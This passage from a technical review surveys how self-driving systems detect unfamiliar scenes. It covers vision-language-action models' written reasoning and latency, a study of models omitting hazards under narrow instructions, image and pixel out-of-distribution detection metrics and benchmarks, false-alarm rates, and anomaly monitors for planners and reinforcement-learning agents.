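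Explanations can also cite things that are not there. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model may invent causes after supervised training, because learning to predict the next word does not force the text to agree with the image. The higher grades after RL suggest improvement, but they combine invented causes with other mistakes, so they do not show how often the model invents causes. Encouragingly, when Manalu and colleagues erased the object an explanation had cited from the camera images and ran three models again, the new explanations did not mention it, although the new path did not always follow the new explanation.

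### The time that reasoning takes

Alpamayo R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation processor, and 29 milliseconds without written reasoning. A car at 50 km/h travels only about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds, but NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, which leaves almost no room for longer reasoning. Longer reasoning would be most useful in unfamiliar scenes, but doubling it from 40 to 80 tokens would bring the total to about 169 milliseconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck.

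The larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, makes the problem worse. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* proposes using it offline to teach smaller models that run in the car. Whether those smaller models keep its knowledge of rare scenes is a separate question.

### Hazards outside the instruction

A model may recognise a hazard and still leave it out of its answer because the instruction concerned something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) named this effect after the human tendency to overlook a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on a task. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped around a lung. Another 36 descriptions covered driving scenes, each with a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a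 child entering the road. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models received each description with three different instructions. The table shows how often they reported the emergency or hazard.

| Instruction | Medical scans | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything significant | about 100% | about 100% |
| Report on the nodule or the vehicle ahead | 8–53% | 58–97% |
| Report only that, and mention nothing else | 0% | 8–33% |

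The last row mostly shows that models obey instructions. The middle row is more worrying, because that instruction did not forbid a warning. Shin attributes the better results in driving to hazards being more conspicuous there.

The effect also appeared with images. When Shin pasted a star onto pictures of chests, GPT-4o mentioned it 96% of the time if told to describe everything, but never while counting ribs. In a further test with 24 medical descriptions and the two narrow instructions, GPT-5 never reported the emergency and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83% to 96% of the time. A second model, told to look for anything the first had left out, found every missing emergency but raised false alarms on three of 24 descriptions that contained no emergency.

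Shin tested general chat models, not driving models, but VLA models have similarly narrow tasks. Alpamayo R1's training explanations include only factors behind the chosen decision, and Poutine's prompt has a fixed list of things to look for, although the list includes "road hazard". Short answers may also contribute to omissions. In Shin's tests, answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the emergency, and Alpamayo R1's 40-token explanations are roughly as short. The car might still avoid a hazard that its explanation omits, because its path also depends directly on the images, but a person or program reading only the explanation would miss the hazard.

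### Understanding or familiar data

The gains on rare scenes could mean that VLA models understand new situations better, or that their training data already contained similar ones. Poutine's score of 7.74 on American roads supports the first possibility, because the model had trained only on driving in Japan, where traffic keeps to the opposite side. Alpamayo R1 also gained more from explanations on difficult clips than on the broader set, and NVIDIA tested it in regions absent from its driving data.

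But a new region can still contain familiar kinds of scene. NVIDIA selected construction zones, cut-ins and obstacles for the clips with explanations, and difficult test clips probably contain many of the same things. Training on 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes, which came from the same collection as the test, helped Poutine more than 83 hours of Japanese driving. In the earlier OpenLongTail result, fine-tuning Alpamayo R1 on random recordings prevented most of its collisions, which also suggests that a close match between training and test data matters a great deal.

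In NVIDIA's comparisons of backbones, one with 7 billion parameters had 11% less path error than one with 0.5 billion, but both were pretrained, so the comparisons do not show whether pretraining helps with situations missing from the driving data. A better test would be to remove every scene with a person directing traffic from the driving logs, train two identical networks on the rest, one with web pretraining and one without, and then test both on the removed scenes.

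If the pretrained network did better, the reason might be that its training data included pictures and descriptions of traffic police from the web. That would still support the claim about pretraining, because relevant examples help a car wherever they come from. A rolling roadblock, for instance, is rare in driving logs, but web pages explain what it is and what drivers should do. A pretrained model may therefore be able to describe the right response, but the tests by Wagner, Manalu and their colleagues give little assurance that its path would match the description.

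## Detecting unfamiliar images and objects

No training method prepares a driving model for every unfamiliar scene, so the car also needs to detect unfamiliar ones. An OOD detector computes a score s(x) for how unusual each input x is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the test that most later work follows. They trained a classifier on one image collection, tested it on a mix of images from that collection and another, and measured how well a score separated the two.

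One common measure of an anomaly detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 50%. Another is FPR95, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. Suppose two anomalies score 9 and 4, and three normal inputs score 5, 3 and 1. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Catching both anomalies takes a threshold just below 4, which also flags the normal input that scored 5, so the FPR95 is 33%.

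Unlike these two measures, average precision depends on how common anomalies are. It averages precision, the share of alarms that are real, as the threshold falls and the detector catches more of the anomalies. A detector that guesses at random gets an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test data.

Several papers on whole images use FPR95 to mean the share of foreign images that pass as normal when 95% of normal images pass. This is a miss rate, and it is not comparable with the FPR95 of the road benchmarks.

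### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own score uses the classifier's highest softmax probability. If p(k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k,

s(x) = 1 − max_k p(k | x)

An input can be flagged as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise and assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the score still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%. Softmax probability can therefore rank inputs fairly well while being useless as a literal measure of confidence.

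The score can also flag familiar objects. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, point out that similar classes compete for probability. A model with separate classes for vans and minibuses might divide the probability evenly between them for an ordinary van, which would then appear more anomalous than a hose that the model confidently classifies as road.

The energy score uses information that softmax throws away. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the class scores f_k(x), so class scores of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as 5 and −3. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall size of the scores by computing

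E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

which is about −10 in the first case and −5 in the second. Training tends to lower the energy of inputs like the training data, so higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing such as dogs and trucks. It gave one of those photographs a softmax probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

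Averaged over six outside datasets, energy cut the miss rate from 51% to 33%. On two of them, textures and house numbers, its AUROC was slightly lower than softmax's. Energy also has the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. If a class score grows without limit as an input moves away from the data, the energy keeps falling, so an extremely unusual input is scored as very familiar.

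### Distance from the training data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, look at the network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes just before the class scores. They treat the features of each class c as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ_c and a spread Σ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud,

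s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which measures distance relative to the normal spread. A departure of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but 16 where it is 0.5. With 95% of normal pictures passing, the basic score caught 55% of house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, against 32% for softmax. Combining features from several layers and slightly altering each input raised that to 96%.

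A network's features may not form the bell-shaped clouds that Mahalanobis distance assumes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a network's features and rejected the assumption. On one CIFAR-10 network, the method's miss rate ranged from 6% to 84% across five datasets of unfamiliar images, so testing on only the easiest one would have made the problem look nearly solved.

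Sun and colleagues drop the assumption. They store the features of every training image, scaled to the same length, and use the distance to the k-th nearest one:

s(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

With k = 50, the average miss rate was 29%, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance, and the range narrowed to 19–48%. Training the network to pull images of the same class closer together reduced the average to 11%. But this network still missed 39% of images from CIFAR-100, which look similar to CIFAR-10 images but belong to different classes.

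Both distance scores depend on what the network has learned to represent. Training favours features that separate the known classes, so the network may discard those that distinguish a hose from a painted line. If it maps both to nearly the same z, no distance measure in that space can separate them.

### Disagreement and reconstruction

An ensemble is a set of M networks trained separately on the same task. Where data is plentiful they should agree, and far from the data they may not. Let p_m be the probabilities from network m, p̄ their average, and H the entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Then

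disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Suppose one network gives a 100% probability that an object is a truck, and another gives a 100% probability that it is a pedestrian. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit. Subtracting the average of the networks' own entropies, which is zero, leaves a disagreement of one bit. If both networks predict 50–50, the average prediction is the same but the disagreement is zero. The first case indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the second may just be due to a blurred image.

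In their review of methods for finding road obstacles, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) note that detectors often use H(p̄) alone, which mixes disagreement between the networks with the uncertainty within each one. An ensemble scored this way came last or next to last in average precision on both benchmarks they review. The disagreement score also fails when every network makes the same mistake, which is likely if all of them learned from the same recordings. Running M networks also multiplies the computation required.

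Reconstruction methods train a network, usually an autoencoder, to rebuild normal images from a compressed version. The anomaly score is the error ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one. This score relies on the network rebuilding unfamiliar things badly, but it often rebuilds them well. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a well-established weakness of autoencoders.

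Shoeb and colleagues describe a cleverer variant that rebuilds the image from the model's own labels. If the model has labelled a hose as road, the generator draws plain road there, and comparing this image with the original reveals the hose. The car has to label the scene, generate an image and compare it with the original within a fraction of a second, and Shoeb and colleagues consider the delay a key disadvantage.

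### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure gives the model practice. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second collection of images, unrelated to the known classes, and minimises

average loss on normal examples + λ · average of H(u, p(x′)) over outliers x′

Here u gives every class the same probability, and the penalty H(u, p(x′)) grows as the model's output p(x′) departs from u. With 19 classes, the model learns to give each about 5% for an outlier. The hope is that it will also spread its probability evenly for strange objects that were in neither collection.

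Detectors trained on example outliers can, to a large extent, recognise other unfamiliar images. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, outlier exposure brought the average miss rate down to 8.5%, and a version that trains on energy scores reached 3.3%. However, the training outliers were a huge assortment of web images, some of which may have resembled the test images. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects still count as out-of-distribution once a model has trained on outliers, and warn that a detector may overfit to its training examples.

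Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more broadly that output-based scores measure uncertainty and feature-based scores measure distance, neither of which is the same as being out-of-distribution. A model can be uncertain about a familiar object, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van at dusk, and can confidently mistake an unfamiliar one, such as a hose, for road. Li and colleagues find that outlier exposure, larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove the mismatch.

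Part of this objection matters less for a car, because an alarm is useful whenever the model may be wrong, even if the input is familiar, as with the half-hidden pedestrian. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors partly on whether they flag likely errors. It uses networks pretrained on very large image collections to estimate how common an image's features are, and reports that the resulting score identifies inputs likely to cause errors in later tasks. Objects that the model misreads confidently, such as the hose, remain the harder problem.

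### From images to pixels

A self-driving car must locate an unfamiliar object as well as detect it, because debris in its lane requires a different response from debris behind a fence. Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, and detectors built on them give every pixel an anomaly score. The main road benchmarks assume a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images with 19 classes, and treat objects outside those classes as unknown.

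LostAndFound (2016) contains real photographs of 37 kinds of small obstacle on the road. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first public benchmark of pixel-by-pixel uncertainty for city driving. One part pastes animals and household objects into Cityscapes images, which makes a large test set easy to produce. Shoeb and colleagues leave that part out of their review because a detector trained on pasted outliers may learn to recognise the pasting. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues) offers one track of 100 test images with anomalies anywhere in the scene and another of 327 with obstacles on the road, some at night or in snow.

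Shoeb and colleagues compare methods on the second of these tracks and on a filtered, 1,043-image version of LostAndFound. LostAndFound resembles Cityscapes in camera, lighting and location, while the SegmentMeIfYouCan images look quite different.

| Method | Average precision, SegmentMeIfYouCan | Average precision, LostAndFound | FPR95, SegmentMeIfYouCan | FPR95, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
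| RbA, with outlier training | 95.1% | 79.3% | 0.08% | 22.6% |
| UEM | 94.4% | 81.0% | 0.10% | 1.5% |
| LR | 92.0% | 83.7% | 0.20% | 100% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% | 85.1% | 0.30% | 4.5% |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 30.1% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Embedding density | 0.8% | 61.7% | 46.4% | 10.4% |

RbA flags pixels that don't match any known class. It had the best average precision of 25 methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan but came seventh of 16 on LostAndFound, where its false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) was nearly 300 times as high as on SegmentMeIfYouCan. PixOOD, which compares small patches with stored examples of each class and needs no outliers for training, came seventh on SegmentMeIfYouCan and first on LostAndFound. UEM, which compares how well a pixel fits a model of outliers with how well it fits the known classes, was the most consistent of the leading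 methods across the two benchmarks.

LR's FPR95 of 100% means that catching 95% of obstacle pixels would require flagging every normal pixel too. LR scores whole segments proposed by a general segmentation model. An object without a proposed segment gets no mask, and LR probably gives its pixels the lowest possible score. LR performs very well on the objects it does find, and has the best object-level results on LostAndFound.

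Embedding density estimates how probable the features of each pixel are. Its sharp drop in performance on SegmentMeIfYouCan probably occurs because unfamiliar cameras, weather and road surfaces make the plain road look improbable too, so the obstacles no longer stand out. A detector that worked well in one country could fail in the same way if a company moved its cars to another.

Shoeb and colleagues also measured outlier exposure on a single network, which removes the design differences between the methods above. With output entropy as the score, outlier exposure raised average precision from 42.7% to 81.5% on SegmentMeIfYouCan and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound. Segmentation of the known classes got worse by about two percentage points, which matters because cars and pedestrians are much more common on the road than unfamiliar objects.

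Even the best scores leave some errors. If the road fills a quarter of a 1920 by 1080 image, an FPR95 of 0.08% means about 400 wrongly flagged pixels per image on average. Both benchmarks discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels when they count objects, so those counts may leave out both scattered errors and correct detections of small debris. They also score only the road area, which a car has to find with another network that can make its own mistakes.

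### Knowing that something is wrong but not where

Genilotti and colleagues tested eight detectors, most of them developed for factory inspection, on AnoVox, a set of simulated street scenes. Their version has 1,850 frames from ten scenes, and about 14.8% of the frames contain an anomaly. The detectors train only on normal frames and use features from a pretrained network. Five of the 30 combinations show the range of results.

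| Detector and feature network | AUROC, whole frames | AUROC, pixels | Average precision, pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, WideResNet | 99% | 89% | 9% | 333 ms |
| PaDiM, WideResNet | 98% | 99% | 28% | 24,000 ms |
| CFA, WideResNet | 96% | 99% | 68% | 195 ms |
| CFA, DeiT-Small | 72% | 99% | 47% | 32 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly, DeiT-Tiny | 99% | 100% | 66% | 19 ms |

PatchCore, which measures the distance from each patch of the image to stored normal patches, almost always ranks a frame with an anomaly above one without, but it can barely locate the anomaly. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its lack of information about position. Since there are only ten scenes, another possible explanation is that some detectors respond to differences between the frames that have little to do with the object.

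PaDiM has a pixel AUROC of 99% but an average precision of 28%. Anomalous pixels are so rare that even a small error rate on normal pixels produces far more false detections than correct ones, and AUROC does not reflect this. The feature network matters as much as the method. Changing the network reduces CFA's performance on whole frames from very good to mediocre.

Tiny-Dinomaly, which learns to rebuild a network's features instead of the image, is accurate and fast enough for a car. Genilotti and colleagues found that its larger version missed objects covering very few pixels and produced poor maps on bends.

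### Objects that get no box

Many driving systems use object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel, and these detectors fail differently. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that training treats every unlabelled object as background, so the detector learns to ignore it. Scoring each box therefore can't flag an object that has no box.

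Their remedy is to add an "unknown" class and generate examples for it:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, such as a penguin or a vacuum cleaner.
2. An image generator paints them into real street scenes, either on empty road or in place of a known object.
3. A second model checks what the generator produced. It tightens the boxes and rejects failures, such as a car that the generator replaced with another car.
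4. An ordinary object detector trains on the altered scenes, with known and unknown objects labelled together.

The main training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial outliers. On the OoDIS benchmark, average precision reached 57.6% for SegmentMeIfYouCan's road obstacles, against 48.5% for the best earlier method. It reached 29.4% against 22.7% on the track where anomalies can appear anywhere, and 39.2% against 22.7% on Fishyscapes. Average precision here also depends on accurate boxes, so these figures are not comparable with the pixel scores above. A larger vision-only detector scored highest on the road obstacles, and one that also takes text as input scored highest on the other two.

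Training the detector with an extra class for outliers raised the share of road obstacles it found from 25.5% to 85.2%. The detector with this class also drew 471 false boxes alongside 474 correct ones, so about half of its warnings were wrong even on a test full of obstacles.

Twenty of the 90 kinds of object on ChatGPT's list also appear in the tests, which might explain part of the success. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained. The text-reading detector did 3.6 points worse on LostAndFound, but it did 4.1 points worse when they removed 20 unrelated kinds instead, so the variety of the list seems to matter more than the overlap. This is good evidence that training on one set of strange objects helps a detector find others.

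Overall accuracy on known classes fell by up to about two points. Bicycles lost 3.5 points and trailers 3.2, while pedestrians lost 0.9, because the worst-affected classes were already rare and the generator had painted over some of their examples. The method thus improves handling of unknown objects partly by reducing accuracy on rare known ones. Using a quarter of the outliers kept most of the benefit on the road obstacles and reduced accuracy on known classes by only 0.4 points.

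### Foreign images that look more likely

Detecting unfamiliar images by learning the distribution p(x) of normal images and flagging improbable ones can fail, because the model may assign unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than normal ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with Glow, a generative model that can compute the likelihood of any image. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images and only 2.39 for images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the house-number images took about 3,300 fewer bits each on average.

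The same effect appeared in two other kinds of generative model, and in Glow with several other pairs of datasets. The effect runs in one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to simple statistics such as the average and variance of the pixels. As a simplified example, suppose each of 3,072 pixel values independently follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely image has every value at zero, but samples essentially never look like that, because their squared distance from the centre is typically about 3,072. Images of house numbers are smoother than photographs of dogs and trucks, and they sit nearer the centre. By the same logic, a camera view filled by the side of a plain white lorry could get a higher likelihood than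 an ordinary street.

Methods that compare two likelihoods partly avoid the problem. UEM divides a pixel's likelihood under a model of outliers by its likelihood under a model of normal data. Whatever makes smooth images likely under both models largely cancels in the ratio. The method needs examples of outliers for training, and these may not resemble real ones.

### What a detector can learn from normal data

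Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asks whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. The standard is probably approximately correct learning, which requires that a method with enough training data come close to the best possible detector with high probability, whatever the distributions involved. Fang proves that in several settings no method can meet this standard.

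Detection is hard when normal and foreign data overlap, because the best detector depends on foreign inputs that aren't in the training data. Suppose a car's training images include some large puddles. In one region the foreign inputs are floods, many of which look just like large puddles, so the best detector there may have to flag puddles and accept some false alarms. In another region the foreign inputs are fallen trees, and flagging puddles only adds false alarms. The training images are the same in both regions, so, as with the purple light in the two cities, developers can't tell from them whether the detector should flag puddles.

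Fang also gives conditions under which a detector can be learned, and argues that the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker standard of learnability, in which the amount of data needed can differ from case to case, and several of the negative results become positive. Engineers still have to know which case applies, and nobody can list in advance the unfamiliar inputs a car will meet on the open road.

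### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Benchmarks contain far more anomalies than roads do. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalous frames and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If the scores of both kinds of frame follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%, close to the best results in AD4AD. Over 100,000 frames, it produces on average

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real alarms
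- 99,999 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

so only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. At ten frames a second, a false alarm comes every two seconds on average, and a real one about every three hours. In a dataset where 14.8% of frames are anomalous, as in AnoVox, 77% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The 5% in the example is a common choice. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both set the threshold so that a high share of normal inputs passes, typically 95%, which builds in one false alarm for every 20 normal frames. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms and misses more anomalies. (Conformal methods, which the next section describes, choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee.)

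A detector that catches 95% of anomalies could wrongly flag only about one normal frame in 105,000 if half of its alarms are to be real. Existing benchmarks are too small to confirm such a low rate. A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,850 independent normal frames could still have a true false-alarm rate of about one in 600 frames, or one a minute.

Tracking detections over time helps filter out false alarms, because a real obstacle stays in view while many errors disappear from one frame to the next. If a detector checks 10 frames per second and raises a false alarm in 5% of them, it raises one every two seconds on average. If the car reacts only to alarms in three frames in a row, and errors in different frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, which is about one every 13 minutes. Waiting for the two extra frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which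 a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres.

Treating errors in successive frames as independent overstates the gain from using several frames, because a shadow or a patch of fresh tarmac that causes an error once will probably cause it again a tenth of a second later. Measuring the actual gain requires video. *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023) cites work on two video datasets for tracking unknown objects. Shoeb and colleagues found that the benchmarks they reviewed score each image separately, and they call for new ones that include motion.

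The car can also ignore alarms outside its intended path. If one false alarm in ten falls on the path, the interval between false alarms grows from two seconds to 20, and the remaining alarms are the ones most likely to matter. The filter would keep an alarm about a hose lying across the lane but discard one about a firefighter at the kerb waving the car back. It also depends on a correct estimate of the path. If a fallen tree hides the road surface, the network that marks the drivable area may leave the tree out, and the filter would then discard the alarm even though the tree blocks the car's path.

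Neither filter helps with a rolling roadblock, because a detector that scores pixels or boxes has no unfamiliar object to find. This is one reason engineers also monitor the planner.

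## Detecting anomalies in planners and reinforcement-learning agents

A rolling roadblock may produce unusual signals in a driving system outside its image detector. Several planners trained on similar recordings may choose different paths, and the patrol car may weave in a way that a prediction model did not forecast. On an icy road, every camera image may look normal while the car slows less than it should for the brake command. Engineers have built monitors for each of these signals, and others that use a language model to check whether the scene makes sense.

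### Disagreement between planners

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, propose robust imitative planning (RIP). They train an ensemble of K networks to copy expert driving, each on a different random sample of the recordings. For a scene x, network k gives each possible path y a score log q_k(y | x), which is higher the more likely an expert would be to drive that path. The planner chooses the path whose worst score is best:

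y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

A further term favours paths that end near the destination. Suppose three networks score two plans at the fire hose.

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Stop before the hose | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A planner that used only network 1's score, or the average score, would keep driving. RIP stops because network 3 gives a very low score to continuing.

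The variance of a plan's scores measures how much the networks disagree and can serve as an alarm. Here the variance is 18 for driving on and 0 for stopping. RIP computes the variance for the plan it has chosen, which here is stopping, so it would raise no alarm. The alarm is for scenes where the networks disagree even about the most cautious plan available.

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the driving simulator CARLA. The planners learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then drove on hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right-angled, none of which that town had. The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

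| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score (RIP) | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The planner that used the most favourable score did no better overall than a single network, so having several networks was not enough. Averaging the scores worked about as well as taking the worst one, and with 40 to 70 runs per column and standard errors of up to 14 points, the results do not show which is better. Most roundabout runs still failed, and choosing cautiously among plans helps only if at least one of them is good.

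Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each of two methods and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop on a dry road.

An adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries an expert when the variance passes a threshold, then trains on the answer. It should need far fewer answers than DAgger, which queries the expert about every situation the policy reaches. In tests with CARLA's autopilot as the expert, success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. The method can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, and it may need many demonstrations. Its threshold is set to limit missed alarms rather than false ones, so a human driver might face frequent requests. Like any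 alarm based on disagreement, it also does not trigger when all the networks make the same mistake.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline RL trains a policy only on recordings, and it has a similar problem with untested plans. Many RL methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and then choose the action with the highest value. If the recordings never show a hard swerve in some situation, the network must extrapolate its value. Choosing the highest value favours actions whose values are overestimated, and the policy never tries those actions during training, so the errors aren't corrected.

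Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

α · [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded)]

The first term is close to the highest value of any action, so the penalty is large when an unrecorded action looks better than the recorded one. Suppose the driver braked, which has a value of 8, and an unrecorded swerve has a value of 11. The bracket is then about 3.05. If training lowers the swerve's value to 5, the bracket falls to about 0.05. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy does not exceed its true value.

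Conservative Q-learning applies its pessimism during training, to unfamiliar actions in recorded situations. The network may still extrapolate badly in unrecorded situations, and the method has no built-in way to detect when this happens. RIP applies its pessimism to the current scene while the car is driving. Both methods can reject a correct but unusual action. For example, when the firefighter waves the car through the oncoming lane, the correct path crosses a centre line that experts almost never cross, so a pessimistic planner may not move.

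### Surprising dynamics

A detector that examines one image or one state at a time cannot tell whether the car is responding normally to its controls. Suppose a car on ice brakes hard for a second and slows only from 50 to 46 km/h. Its new speed and the view through the windscreen are both ordinary, so the anomaly appears only in the transition between states. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) defined the task of detecting such changes in dynamics and built benchmarks for it from common RL environments. RL researchers often call changed dynamics a "semantic" anomaly, although such a change need not involve an odd combination of familiar objects.

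Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, compare what happens after each action with what a learned model predicted. Their method, PEDM, works as follows:

1. The trained policy runs in its normal environment, and five networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each outputs a bell curve rather than a single value.
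2. In use, PEDM draws 200 predictions from each network, 1,000 in all.
3. It measures the squared error of each prediction against the state that followed. The smallest error is the anomaly score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold set on held-out normal runs.

Suppose the predictions for a braking car range from 28 to 34 km/h. If the car slows to 33, at least one prediction will be close, so the score will be near zero. If it slows only to 46, the closest prediction is 12 km/h away, so the score is 12² = 144.

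The researchers tested PEDM on four simulated machines by changing their mass, altering their actions or applying an outside force. The table gives AUROC for severe disturbances.

| Detector | Cart balancing a pole | Running robot | Pushing arm | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of states | 39% | 69% | 58% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbours, states only | 49% | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 65% | 93% | 81% | 76% |
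| PEDM | 96% | 93% | 85% | 90% |

The cart-pole task shows most clearly why monitoring states alone is not enough to detect anomalies. The policy corrected the disturbances so well that the pole stayed in familiar positions, which left little for a detector of unfamiliar positions to find. PEDM detected that the same actions were having different effects. For disturbances of about 1%, its AUROC was 47% to 58%, close to guessing. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because such disturbances barely affected the policy's reward.

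Using the spread of the predictions as the score, instead of their error, lowered AUROC to between 48% and 74%, probably because the networks often made similar, confident mistakes about anomalous states. This is a reason for caution about RIP's alarm, which also relies on disagreement. Prediction error reveals mistakes that all the networks share, but only after the car has acted, so a monitor that uses it would detect the ice only once the car had failed to slow.

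### Disturbances that build up slowly

Some faults make each step only slightly unusual. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dirt on a camera lens, which causes the same error in successive readings. To simulate this, they trained policies with random noise, then made each noise value depend on earlier ones without changing the noise's overall size. PEDM's AUROC averaged 59% when the noise affected observations and 57% when it affected the environment.

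The detector DEXTER examines the last ten steps together. From each measured quantity it extracts statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, and passes them to an isolation forest. An isolation forest cuts the data at random until every point is separated from the rest. Unusual points need fewer cuts, so a lower average number of cuts gives a higher anomaly score A_t.

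A second step, CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

where Ā is the average score in normal operation. If Ā is 0.40 and a dirty lens raises the score to 0.45, no single step stands out, but S_t grows by 0.05 each time and reaches a threshold of 1 after 20 steps. In the simplest test, this version of DEXTER took 20 to 28 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM with the same addition raised none within the 200-step limit.

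Severe disturbances reversed the result. On the cart, PEDM with CUSUM raised an alarm within three steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

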